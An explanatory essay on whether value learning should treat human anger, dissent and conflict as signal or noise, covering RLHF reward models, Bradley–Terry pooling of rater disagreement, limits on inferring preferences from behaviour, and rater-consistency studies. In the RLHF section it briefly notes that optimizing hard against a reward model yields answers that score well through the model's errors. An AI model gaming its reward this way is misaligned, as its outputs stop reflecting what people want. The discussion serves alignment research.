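# Should value learning treat human anger, dissent and conflict as signal or noise?

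## How does an AI system learn values from human feedback, and what counts as noise?

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want or value from their behaviour, judgments or words, and then act on it. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, pointed out that the field was attempting this without a satisfactory definition of human values. Instead of defining values, developers have mostly shown people several answers from a system, asked which is best, and trained the system towards the answers they picked.

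Some human feedback is angry, some contradicts what most other people said, and some comes from people who want incompatible things. A developer can discard such feedback as error or keep it as evidence about what people value, and the choice affects what the finished system does. Knowing how the usual training method treats disagreement by default helps explain why this choice matters.

### From judgments to behaviour

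That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that has learned only to continue text, which makes it a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of such a model continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers so that it replies to questions, and then use the human comparisons.

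Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the whole process for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly through a screening test, as raters, the people who score or compare a system's outputs. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine answers. The team then split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. Records of which answer a rater preferred are called preference data.

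The second step fits a reward model to those data. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the answers that raters preferred tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. It is used to score answers that no rater has seen, because people are far too slow to judge every output that training requires.

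In the third step, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this step and no new human labels. They added a penalty that kept the model close to its earlier version, because a reward model only approximates human preferences, and optimizing hard against it produces answers that score well because of its errors. They acknowledged that the procedure transmits the values of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who wrote their instructions.

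One variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, this does not solve the problem of combining different people's preferences, because DPO still uses an implicit difference in reward. RLHF is also now only part of the training that follows the text-prediction stage. Lambert describes it as one component alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF is still the main method for training style, tone and preferences that are hard to write down, and many developers now mix human judgments with judgments from other AI models.

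### Where the formula puts disagreement

To turn choices into scores, a reward model needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compared this formula to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

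As a model of psychology, the formula describes a single judge who has a fixed opinion of how good each answer is but expresses it unreliably, making more mistakes when the two answers are close. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses the general version of this assumption, known as noisy or Boltzmann rationality. A number, often written β, sets how reliable the judge is. The judge chooses at random when β is zero and comes closer to always picking the better option as β approaches infinity.

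The assumption of a single fallible judge was plausible in the work that launched modern RLHF. Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. There was usually a task to get right, so a wrong choice was usually a mistake. The team assumed a 10% chance that a person answered at random, reasoning that people slip at a constant rate however obvious the better clip is. People could also mark two clips as impossible to compare, and the team left those answers out of the data. The method therefore accounted for error from the beginning, but it had no way to represent two people who wanted the robot to do different things.

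Language-model developers kept the formula but used many raters instead of a single judge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, reported significant disagreement among raters who understood the task in a similar way and were trying to be consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) formalizes the mismatch between raters, who each have their own utility for each answer plus some random noise, and the pipeline, which fits one scalar reward to everyone's pooled choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one common truth. They add that it has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

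### Doubt and division

Suppose two groups of ten raters each compare answers A and B. In the first group, every rater mildly prefers A and would pick it seven times in ten if asked repeatedly. In the second, seven raters are certain that A is better and three are certain that B is. A will get about 70% of the first group's labels and exactly 70% of the second's.

Training picks the score gap that makes the recorded choices most probable. For a single pair with many labels, the predicted probability at that gap equals the observed share. The gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, for both groups.

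| | Ten raters who each lean 70/30 | Seven certain of A, three certain of B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of labels for A | 70% | 70% |
| Score gap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| Chance that two different raters disagree | 42% | 47% |
| Chance that one rater changes answer when asked again | 42% | 0% |

The fitted score does not distinguish a group of unsure raters from a group whose members disagree with each other. The usual statistic for agreement between raters barely distinguishes them either, and the small difference in the third row disappears in a large pool with the same proportions. Only the last row clearly separates the two groups, and filling it in requires asking the same person the same question twice.

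Real preference data seldom allow this. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled only once, so most pairs had neither a repeat label from the same contractor nor a label from a second one. Where they did measure agreement, their training raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That figure could come from a pool of identical raters who each had an 84% chance of choosing one answer on every pair, or from a pool in which 84% of people were sure of one answer and 16% were just as sure of the other.

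*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) generalizes the problem using the term "hidden context", which covers anything that influences a rater's choice but is not available to the reward model. This includes momentary lapses of attention and, because developers pool the labels anonymously, the rater's identity. The reward model learns a probability averaged over all hidden context, so a rater's passing inconsistency and a lasting difference in values are averaged in the same way.

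Better data can partly separate one rater's uncertainty from disagreement among raters. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes an interface where raters mark a range on a scale instead of a single point. A wide range shows that a rater is unsure, while narrow ranges that don't overlap show that raters disagree. Rankings also help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the mixture of rater types requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. InstructGPT's raters produced such rankings, but the loss function used them only as pairs.

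If the finished system always gives answer A, everyone in the first group gets an answer they mildly prefer, but three people in the second group get the one they are sure is worse. Training tends to push the system towards always giving A. In an idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e raised to the product of the score gap and a strength setting. With even starting odds and our gap of 0.85, the model gives A 70% of the time at a setting of 1 and almost 99% of the time at a setting of 5.

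Before training starts, many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers and record only the winner, which turns a 70% preference into a unanimous one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested the effect on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Their Bradley–Terry reward models separated the two answers about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual label. The formula does not require this result, since a split pair should get a smaller gap in scores than a unanimous one. In practice, however, a reward model has to generalize from thin data, and these models lost that distinction as well.

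When there are more than two possible answers, pooling raters' comparisons works as a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues point out that this rule favours broadly acceptable answers over those that some people love and others hate. Dissent therefore lowers an answer's score, but the score doesn't show who objected or why.

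### Signal and noise depend on the target

Calling disagreement "noise" assumes that there is a true label. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, define noise as "any unwanted variation that obscures the true label of a piece of data", and ask which tasks have such a label. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one, so a rater who disagrees with it has miscounted. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on the rater's own beliefs and experience, so they want to keep and analyse the disagreement. Most tasks lie somewhere in between, and raters make some plain mistakes on even the most subjective ones.

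Their scale sorts tasks, but the rest of the argument about anger and dissent depends on a finer distinction, between signal and noise in single labels. Signal is variation in feedback that carries information about the thing someone wants to estimate, and noise is variation that carries none. The same label can be either. If a developer wants to know which answer most of the group prefers, the vote of one of the three people who were certain of B adds nothing once it is clear that the majority prefers A, and in a small sample it could point to the wrong answer. If the developer wants to know what that person values, the vote is close to the best evidence available. To measure how divided the group is, the developer needs all three dissenting votes.

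If a rater clicks at random, the clicks are noise for each of those purposes. They are still useful in a quality check, which estimates whether the rater is paying attention.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that some ratings may reflect no preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and such answers are called non-attitudes. A rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference, and training on it is defensible, but another rater may answer just as inconsistently without having any preference. So some of the 70/30 raters in the first group could be torn, while others might have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe raters who answer consistently but still mislead, because one takes "helpful" to mean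 informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, so their ratings are good evidence about different questions. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) likewise lists ambiguity and subjective interpretation, alongside plural values, among the causes of rater disagreement.

Sometimes the target is implicit in a technical choice. One common refinement of the standard model gives each rater a reliability number. A statistical review of RLHF, which shares its main title with Lambert's book, discusses the limits of this approach (2026). A single number per person cannot show that someone is reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. The model also measures every rater's reliability against the same set of scores, so a rater who consistently holds a minority view will tend to look careless.

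### Anger, dissent and conflict

Anger, dissent and conflict are different kinds of thing, and we may learn little about one from evidence about another. People often confuse them, partly because they often occur together.

Anger is an emotional response to a perceived wrong or slight. A user who has asked three times for a letter without bullet points, and got bullet points each time, types in capitals that the assistant is useless. Dissent is a judgment that departs from the majority's. A rater who prefers the shorter of two answers when the other nine chose the longer is dissenting, and may not be irritated at all. People can also be angry without dissenting, as when ten raters all reject an answer that mocks a grieving widow and one of them adds a furious comment.

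Conflict is a situation in which no outcome gives everyone what they want. For example, two people share a flat where an AI model controls the heating. One wants 17 degrees to keep the bill down, and the other wants 21. Neither has made an error, and both may be good-humoured about it. People can also be in conflict without disagreeing, as when two patients both think the nine o'clock appointment is the best one and both want it.

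Dissent does not always produce conflict, either. If one person likes short answers and another likes long ones, a system that tailors its answers to each user can satisfy both. Their preferences conflict when one model with a single set of scores has to serve them both. Some of the conflict in preference data therefore comes from the decision to train one model for everybody.

Anger, dissent and conflict also leave different traces. Dissent is visible as a minority label if more than one person has judged the pair. Anger hardly shows up in a comparison, because raters click the same button whether they reject a response furiously or mildly. Even where raters can express strength of feeling, that information may be discarded before training. Lambert notes that early work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a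 two-way choice to train the reward model. Anger reaches developers more often through the thumbs-down button and through what users write in the conversation.

A bare choice also leaves out the reason for it. Sotala raised this objection to economists' notion of preference, which he described as a black box that outputs decisions. He drew on appraisal theories in psychology, which hold that an emotion results from a person's evaluation of an event. Sadness, for instance, follows from the judgment that something is lost for good. If anger works the same way, an angry message may contain a judgment about what went wrong that a click does not, though that judgment may be mistaken.

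There are four broad approaches. The first is to filter the feedback. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or discount responses that show no sign of an underlying preference before combining the rest. The second is to represent the disagreement, as Zhang and colleagues and Siththaranjan and colleagues do with reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer. The third is to interpret the feedback, treating an outburst or an odd vote as a clue to a reason that the label omits. The fourth, proposed by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is for the people with a stake in a system to negotiate the standards it should follow, instead of having a formula average their conflicting views.

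## Can behaviour alone show whether an outburst expresses a value?

Interpreting an outburst means inferring what someone wanted from what they did. Suppose a colleague presents Maya's slides as his own, and she calls him a thief in front of the whole team. She reacts this way whenever someone takes credit for her work, and is otherwise polite. At least three explanations fit this pattern.

| Reading | What Maya wants | How she chooses what to do |
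|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | To hurt colleagues who cross her | Competently: she picks an insult that hurts |
| Fair-minded | Credit for her own work | Badly when angry: she shouts when a quiet word would work better |
| Reversed | To have her work stolen | She always aims at the opposite of what she wants, and then chooses as in the fair-minded reading |

Under each reading, Maya shouts at this colleague and at the next one who treats her the same way. But a system that accepted the spiteful reading would help her hurt people, if it should serve hostile wishes at all. A system that accepted the fair-minded reading would help her get her name on the slides, and one that accepted the reversed reading would help her colleagues steal more of her work.

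### Why watching for longer does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation cannot settle which reading is right. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. p turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The behaviour, π, is what the person would do in every situation. A pair of p and R fits that behaviour if p(R) = π.

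They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line and uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour, π. Maya could want credit, revenge or something unrelated to her colleague, and some planner would still have her shout at the colleague.

More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what Maya would do in every situation. If she passes up an easy chance to humiliate the colleague the next day, someone who holds the spiteful reading can say that she still wants revenge but gets careless about it after a night's sleep. A system can't avoid the risk by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann used an earlier result to show that, whatever the system does, Maya could have a reward function for which it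 does at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour leaves some doubt about what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that the same course of action can be best under many reward functions. Researchers can narrow these down by assuming that they know the value of one action in each situation, which Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous". They can also watch the person in two sufficiently different environments, but this works only if they already know how the person turns wants into actions. They don't know that about someone who makes unknown mistakes.

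### Why simplicity may not help either

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The reversed reading of Maya looks needlessly complicated, so this rule might eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Any explanation of Maya's behaviour also provides a program that generates it, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines of code can turn that program into explanations that fit perfectly but are useless. In one, Maya wants nothing and just follows her list of behaviours. In another, she wants only to do whatever she in fact does, and she always succeeds. In a reasonable programming language, these explanations are at most slightly longer than the shortest possible one. The reversed reading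 is about as short as the fair-minded one, because it only adds minus signs to the planner and the reward function: (−p)(−R) = p(R).

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that a sensible explanation is longer than the useless ones, because it has to include the size of every bias. For example, people offer more for goods after seeing a high but irrelevant number. This effect, called anchoring, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and an explanation that separates wants from mistakes has to include such details. Proving the conjecture would require a formal definition of "sensible", which would probably solve the whole problem.

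A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that simplicity might be enough. If Maya's behaviour really does come from her wants and her flawed way of pursuing them, the sensible explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. The useless explanations contain a copy of the behaviour, and the shortest way to write that copy might be to start from the sensible explanation. They would then be slightly longer than the sensible explanation, so choosing the shortest one would give the right answer. The critic added that the original argument would count equally against physics. A physicist could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists every event in history, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in science.

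Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, and the equivalent task here is to predict what Maya will do. Dividing her behaviour into wants and mistakes is a further step, which even someone with unlimited data and computing power would still have to take. The critic countered that physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, which requires separating the laws from the starting conditions. Armstrong also argued that the sensible explanation contains a full account of Maya's biases, which a program that only generates her behaviour doesn't need. The sensible explanation could still be the shortest if there were a simple way to derive the biases from the behaviour, but nobody has found one.

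Neither side proved its case. The critic showed that a complicated explanation can be the shortest, but didn't show that the sensible explanation is the shortest. The critic also suspected that favouring simple explanations would fail for other reasons. Both sides were discussing an ideal learner that knows everything a person would do and can search through every possible program. A system that has only three angry messages from a user must rely on further assumptions, whichever side is right.

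Most people would settle on the fair-minded reading of Maya within seconds. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, attributes this ease to empathy. "Thor is angry" feels like a simpler explanation of lightning than electromagnetism because we already have the mental machinery for understanding anger. A programmer who had to write that machinery from scratch would find the Thor explanation much more complicated. Armstrong concludes that a person's preferences are an interpretation we choose to make, not a fact about the person.

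We can accept the theorem without going that far, because there may be facts about Maya's wants that her behaviour doesn't reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls with a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think that her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If we could inspect the procedure in Alice's head, we might see which goal she had, though we would first need to know what each part of the procedure represented.

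### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Inferring values from behaviour also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can derive these beliefs from observation alone. People must share many of them, since we often agree about one another's motives, but it is hard to find assumptions that a system could use.

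One possible assumption is that people's later regrets are accurate. If Maya says the next day that she shouldn't have shouted and only wanted her name on the slides, this assumption supports the fair-minded reading. *Normative assumptions*, a 2017 post about regret, applies the idea to someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone and says they are happy with the sword and unhappy with the phone. If we take them at their word, they want the sword, but they could still be a bad liar who tried to hide that preference and failed. Repeated trials make this less plausible if the person's actions keep matching their words. The assumption also needs limits, because people thank relatives for presents they dislike, and Maya may be apologising because her manager told her to.

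Common judgments about bias are another source. Almost everyone would call it a bias if a buyer offered less for something after hearing a low, irrelevant number. A second post, *Normative assumptions*, considers a buyer who offers less after the seller insults them. It counts the lower offer as partly rational, and as perfectly rational if the whole exchange is public. By this standard, we have more reason to read a value into an angry reaction than into a reaction to an irrelevant number. But this is one person's classification, and the post concedes that other people and cultures would draw the lines differently, so people who agree about irrelevant numbers may still disagree about insults.

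Psychology could supply many assumptions at once, including theories of what triggers anger. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of preferences and biases let a system interpret the psychology literature and learn the rest from it. In the pessimistic scenario, the system can't learn from the literature because it first needs some grasp of what a preference is to treat a psychology paper as information about people, rather than as one more thing that people produce. The brain may also not separate preferences from biases. The moral preference for purity, for instance, reuses part of the emotion of disgust. If anger is similarly mixed up with values, labelling a few outbursts won't teach a system to classify the others.

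In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If Maya shouts but disapproves of shouting, the gap is probably due to bias. The method doesn't help when the same bias affects both her actions and her approval.

A person's other values are also useful evidence. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines that Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. If we know that he hates anchovies, a mistake is more likely. De Font-Reaulx argues that we can infer many of a person's values from their other values in this way, because people want most things as a means to something else. If Maya always makes sure that junior staff get credit for their work, her outburst looks more like a demand for fairness than like spite. This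 is good evidence, but here too we have to assume that she generally acts in line with what she wants.

A wrong assumption can do more damage than a missing one. In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, Armstrong (2022) summarises a paper written with Rebecca Gorman. They warn that systems trained on behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. A system that made this mistake about Maya's shouting might give her more occasions to shout.

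### Treating a reaction as a choice

Developers can learn something from Maya without a complete account of her psychology. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose a method that covers many kinds of human reaction. The developer lists what else the person could have done and works out what each option would mean for the system's behaviour. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that the person preferred it to stop.

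The probability of each choice follows a formula:

P(choice) = exp(β × r(choice)) / (sum of exp(β × r(option)) over all the options)

Here r is the reward of the behaviour that an option stands for, and β again measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The system starts with a probability for each possible reward function, then gives more weight to those under which the person's choice was likely.

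The theorem still applies, because the formula makes a normative assumption about the planner. It assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their slips are random. A positive β rules out the reversed reading from the start and makes observation useful again. If the colleague quietly corrects the slides and Maya calms down, the fair-minded reading becomes more likely. If she turns down the correction and chooses to make a public scene instead, the spiteful reading becomes more likely.

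How a system should interpret anger depends heavily on the alternatives it assumes the person had. Jeon and colleagues point to evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. A user who shouts at a normally excellent assistant over a small slip may still think it better than an assistant that escapes anger because users expect little of it. The user could also have typed a calm correction, so the decision to shout conveys more than the complaint. But developers can get the list of alternatives wrong. A user who never noticed the thumbs-down button didn't choose shouting over clicking it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

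### How much one shout tells us

We can use the same approach to answer a narrower question than what someone values, namely whether the system wronged the user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system wrongs the user in 20 conversations out of 100. The average user shouts in 60% of those 20, which makes 12 shouts, and in 10% of the other 80, which makes 8. So 12 of the 20 shouts follow a real wrong, and hearing a shout raises the estimated probability that the system wronged the user from 20% to 60%.

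If the system wrongs a short-tempered user in 20 of 100 conversations, the user might shout in 60% of those (12) and 50% of the other 80 (40). When this user shouts, the probability that the system wronged them is then 12/52, or 23%. For a calm user who shouts as often when wronged but in only 1% of the other conversations, it is 94%.

| User | Shouts if wronged | Shouts otherwise | Chance of a wrong after a shout | Chance of a wrong after no shout |
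|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Short-tempered | 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| Calm | 60% | 1% | 94% | 9% |

A developer who deletes every angry message leaves the estimate at 20%. This discards very strong evidence from the calm user, but for the short-tempered user the estimate is only three points too low. A system that applied the average user's rates to the short-tempered user would put the chance at 60%, which is 37 points too high and a much larger error than deleting the message would cause.

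*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found the same pattern in simulations of people whose goals were known. When a system treated someone's systematic bias as random error, its conclusions could be worse than if it had learned nothing. When it assumed the right type of bias, it often did much better, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong. A developer may therefore gain a lot from knowing that a user is short-tempered, even without measuring exactly how short-tempered.

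Chan and colleagues also found that irrational people can reveal more than rational ones if the system has the right model of them. In a driving task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferred speed, and so revealed almost nothing about it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. Watching that driver gave the system about half the information it was missing. Shouting may be informative in the same way, since a user who stays polite however badly the system behaves gives it nothing to learn from. But the people in the study were simulated, and the system benefited only if it knew how their irrationality worked.

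Jeon and colleagues combine several reactions from one person by multiplying their probabilities, which is valid if the reactions are independent once we know what the person wants. In our example, two independent shouts from the average user about the same incident would raise the estimate to 90%. If one bad mood caused both shouts, the second would raise the estimate much less.

A person's rates can also change as they learn to use a system. A new user may shout because they haven't learned how to phrase a request, and shout less often once they have. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the preferences of people who are still learning to act well. They prove guarantees for some combinations of method and learner, and show that no guarantee is possible for others.

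Developers can't get the rates in the table by counting shouts. The average user shouts in 20 conversations out of 100. Someone who shouts equally often whether or not the system has wronged them can produce the same count, but their shouts are no evidence of whether it did. To tell these two users apart, somebody has to review a sample of the conversations and judge when the system was at fault.

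## Why do people giving feedback disagree?

Reviewers of those conversations will sometimes disagree about who was at fault, just as raters disagree about which of two answers is better. One rater may have clicked without reading, and another may have had to choose despite having no opinion. Raters may also have understood the question differently, been in a bad mood, or wanted different things from the system. These causes all produce the same kind of label, but they call for different treatment.

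### Unclear requests and differences of taste

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement by reading the answers that divided people in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between a rater's two scores as a preference. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers used the full set.

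A pair of answers counts as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless every rater either called it a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters found one answer significantly better while others said the same of the other answer.

Zhang and colleagues then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers tested the list on 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

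| Class | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
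| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in an answer | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters chose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described what such a server is like, while the other began to imitate its command line. Raters who disagreed about that pair may have wanted the same thing from the system but interpreted the user's request differently.

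These results count against the idea that disagreement is random error. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to predict from the text alone which pairs would divide raters. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Disagreement caused by slips that were equally likely on every pair would be impossible to predict, but raters may slip more often on pairs that are hard to compare.

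But the results don't show deep moral conflict either. People who disagree about how long an answer about necklaces should be can share the same ethics. Moral differences are more likely to explain some of the disputes over refusals. For example, when a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one answer listed some and the other said there are none. Disputes over two ways of refusing made up a fifth of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and none of those in HelpSteer2, so the amount of moral disagreement in a dataset depends heavily on which requests it includes.

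Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, without asking the raters or having them judge the pairs again. If a rater chose at random between a long answer and a short one, any resulting disagreement would probably be attributed to length. The three coders also agreed only moderately about the causes, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

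### Differences in values

To use ratings as evidence about values, we need to know something about the raters. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). They chose many borderline requests and collected information about each person's background, moral values and experience online. People who had encountered more abuse online gave higher harm ratings on average, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones, patterns that random clicking would not produce.

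The patterns were weak, however. Raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27%. The low figures for traits partly reflect the study's design, because much of the variation comes from differences between the requests, which no fact about the raters could explain. Questionnaires also miss some of people's values. Still, knowing someone's background would rarely tell a developer why that person disagreed about a particular request. Someone who rates every request ten points higher than others do may care more about harm, or may just use the scale differently.

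### People who disagree with themselves

Another way to separate the causes is to ask people the same question again, as the example of the two groups of ten raters suggested. This tests whether each rater gives the same answer both times, which even a rater who always disagrees with the majority can do.

Survey researchers have used such tests for decades, and Ghafouri and colleagues apply two of their ideas to AI feedback. One is the non-attitude, an answer given without a real opinion behind it. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have answered only to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Results can change dramatically when surveys add a "don't know" option.

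The other idea is the constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate, though both describe the same fact. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference still reflects things the person cares about, so it contains some information about values.

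People's comparisons of AI answers can be inconsistent too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people chose between answers to their own past questions. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They picked the same answer 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

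If all the other 24 were switches to the opposite answer, two people with identical tastes and this level of self-consistency would disagree on about 32% of pairs. InstructGPT's raters disagreed with one another 27% of the time, so inconsistency alone could produce that much disagreement. However, some of the 24 may have been moves to "about the same", and ten people are a small sample.

How often raters agree with themselves also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they later saw the same pair in reverse order, they gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for meaning. Repeating a rating out of five is harder than choosing the same one of two responses again, so these raters were fairly consistent.

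*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study in which people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, and faced the same choices on ten occasions over two weeks. The stability of their answers depended on how difficult they found the choice and, less clearly, on how long they took. Careless people would waver on easy choices too, but someone who wavers only on hard ones may care a great deal about both patients, so inconsistent answers do not always show a lack of values.

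People can also change their minds. In a later kidney study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants saw the same six scenarios twice in each session, with sessions on different days. Someone who gives different answers within a session is probably unsure, while someone who is consistent within each session but changes between sessions may have reconsidered.

Asking raters to confirm their earlier choices is a poor substitute for asking them the question again. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters did not notice when experimenters swapped their recorded preferences, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

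### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing feedback datasets, PluriHarms and PRISM. In PRISM, people scored AI responses on a 100-point scale. The researchers used software to pick out pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% of 673 were. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted, since it was 55% in a check that used the same similarity threshold but about 44,000 pairs.

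Similar items can deserve different scores, so exact repeats are stronger evidence. In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases where one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. In the most striking example, a user wrote "Hello", the model returned the greeting and offered to help, and the user scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted the 44 cases into four groups.

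| Explanation | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A correct answer about the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting hobby | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that people who lead insurrections are not good people | 63 and 85 |

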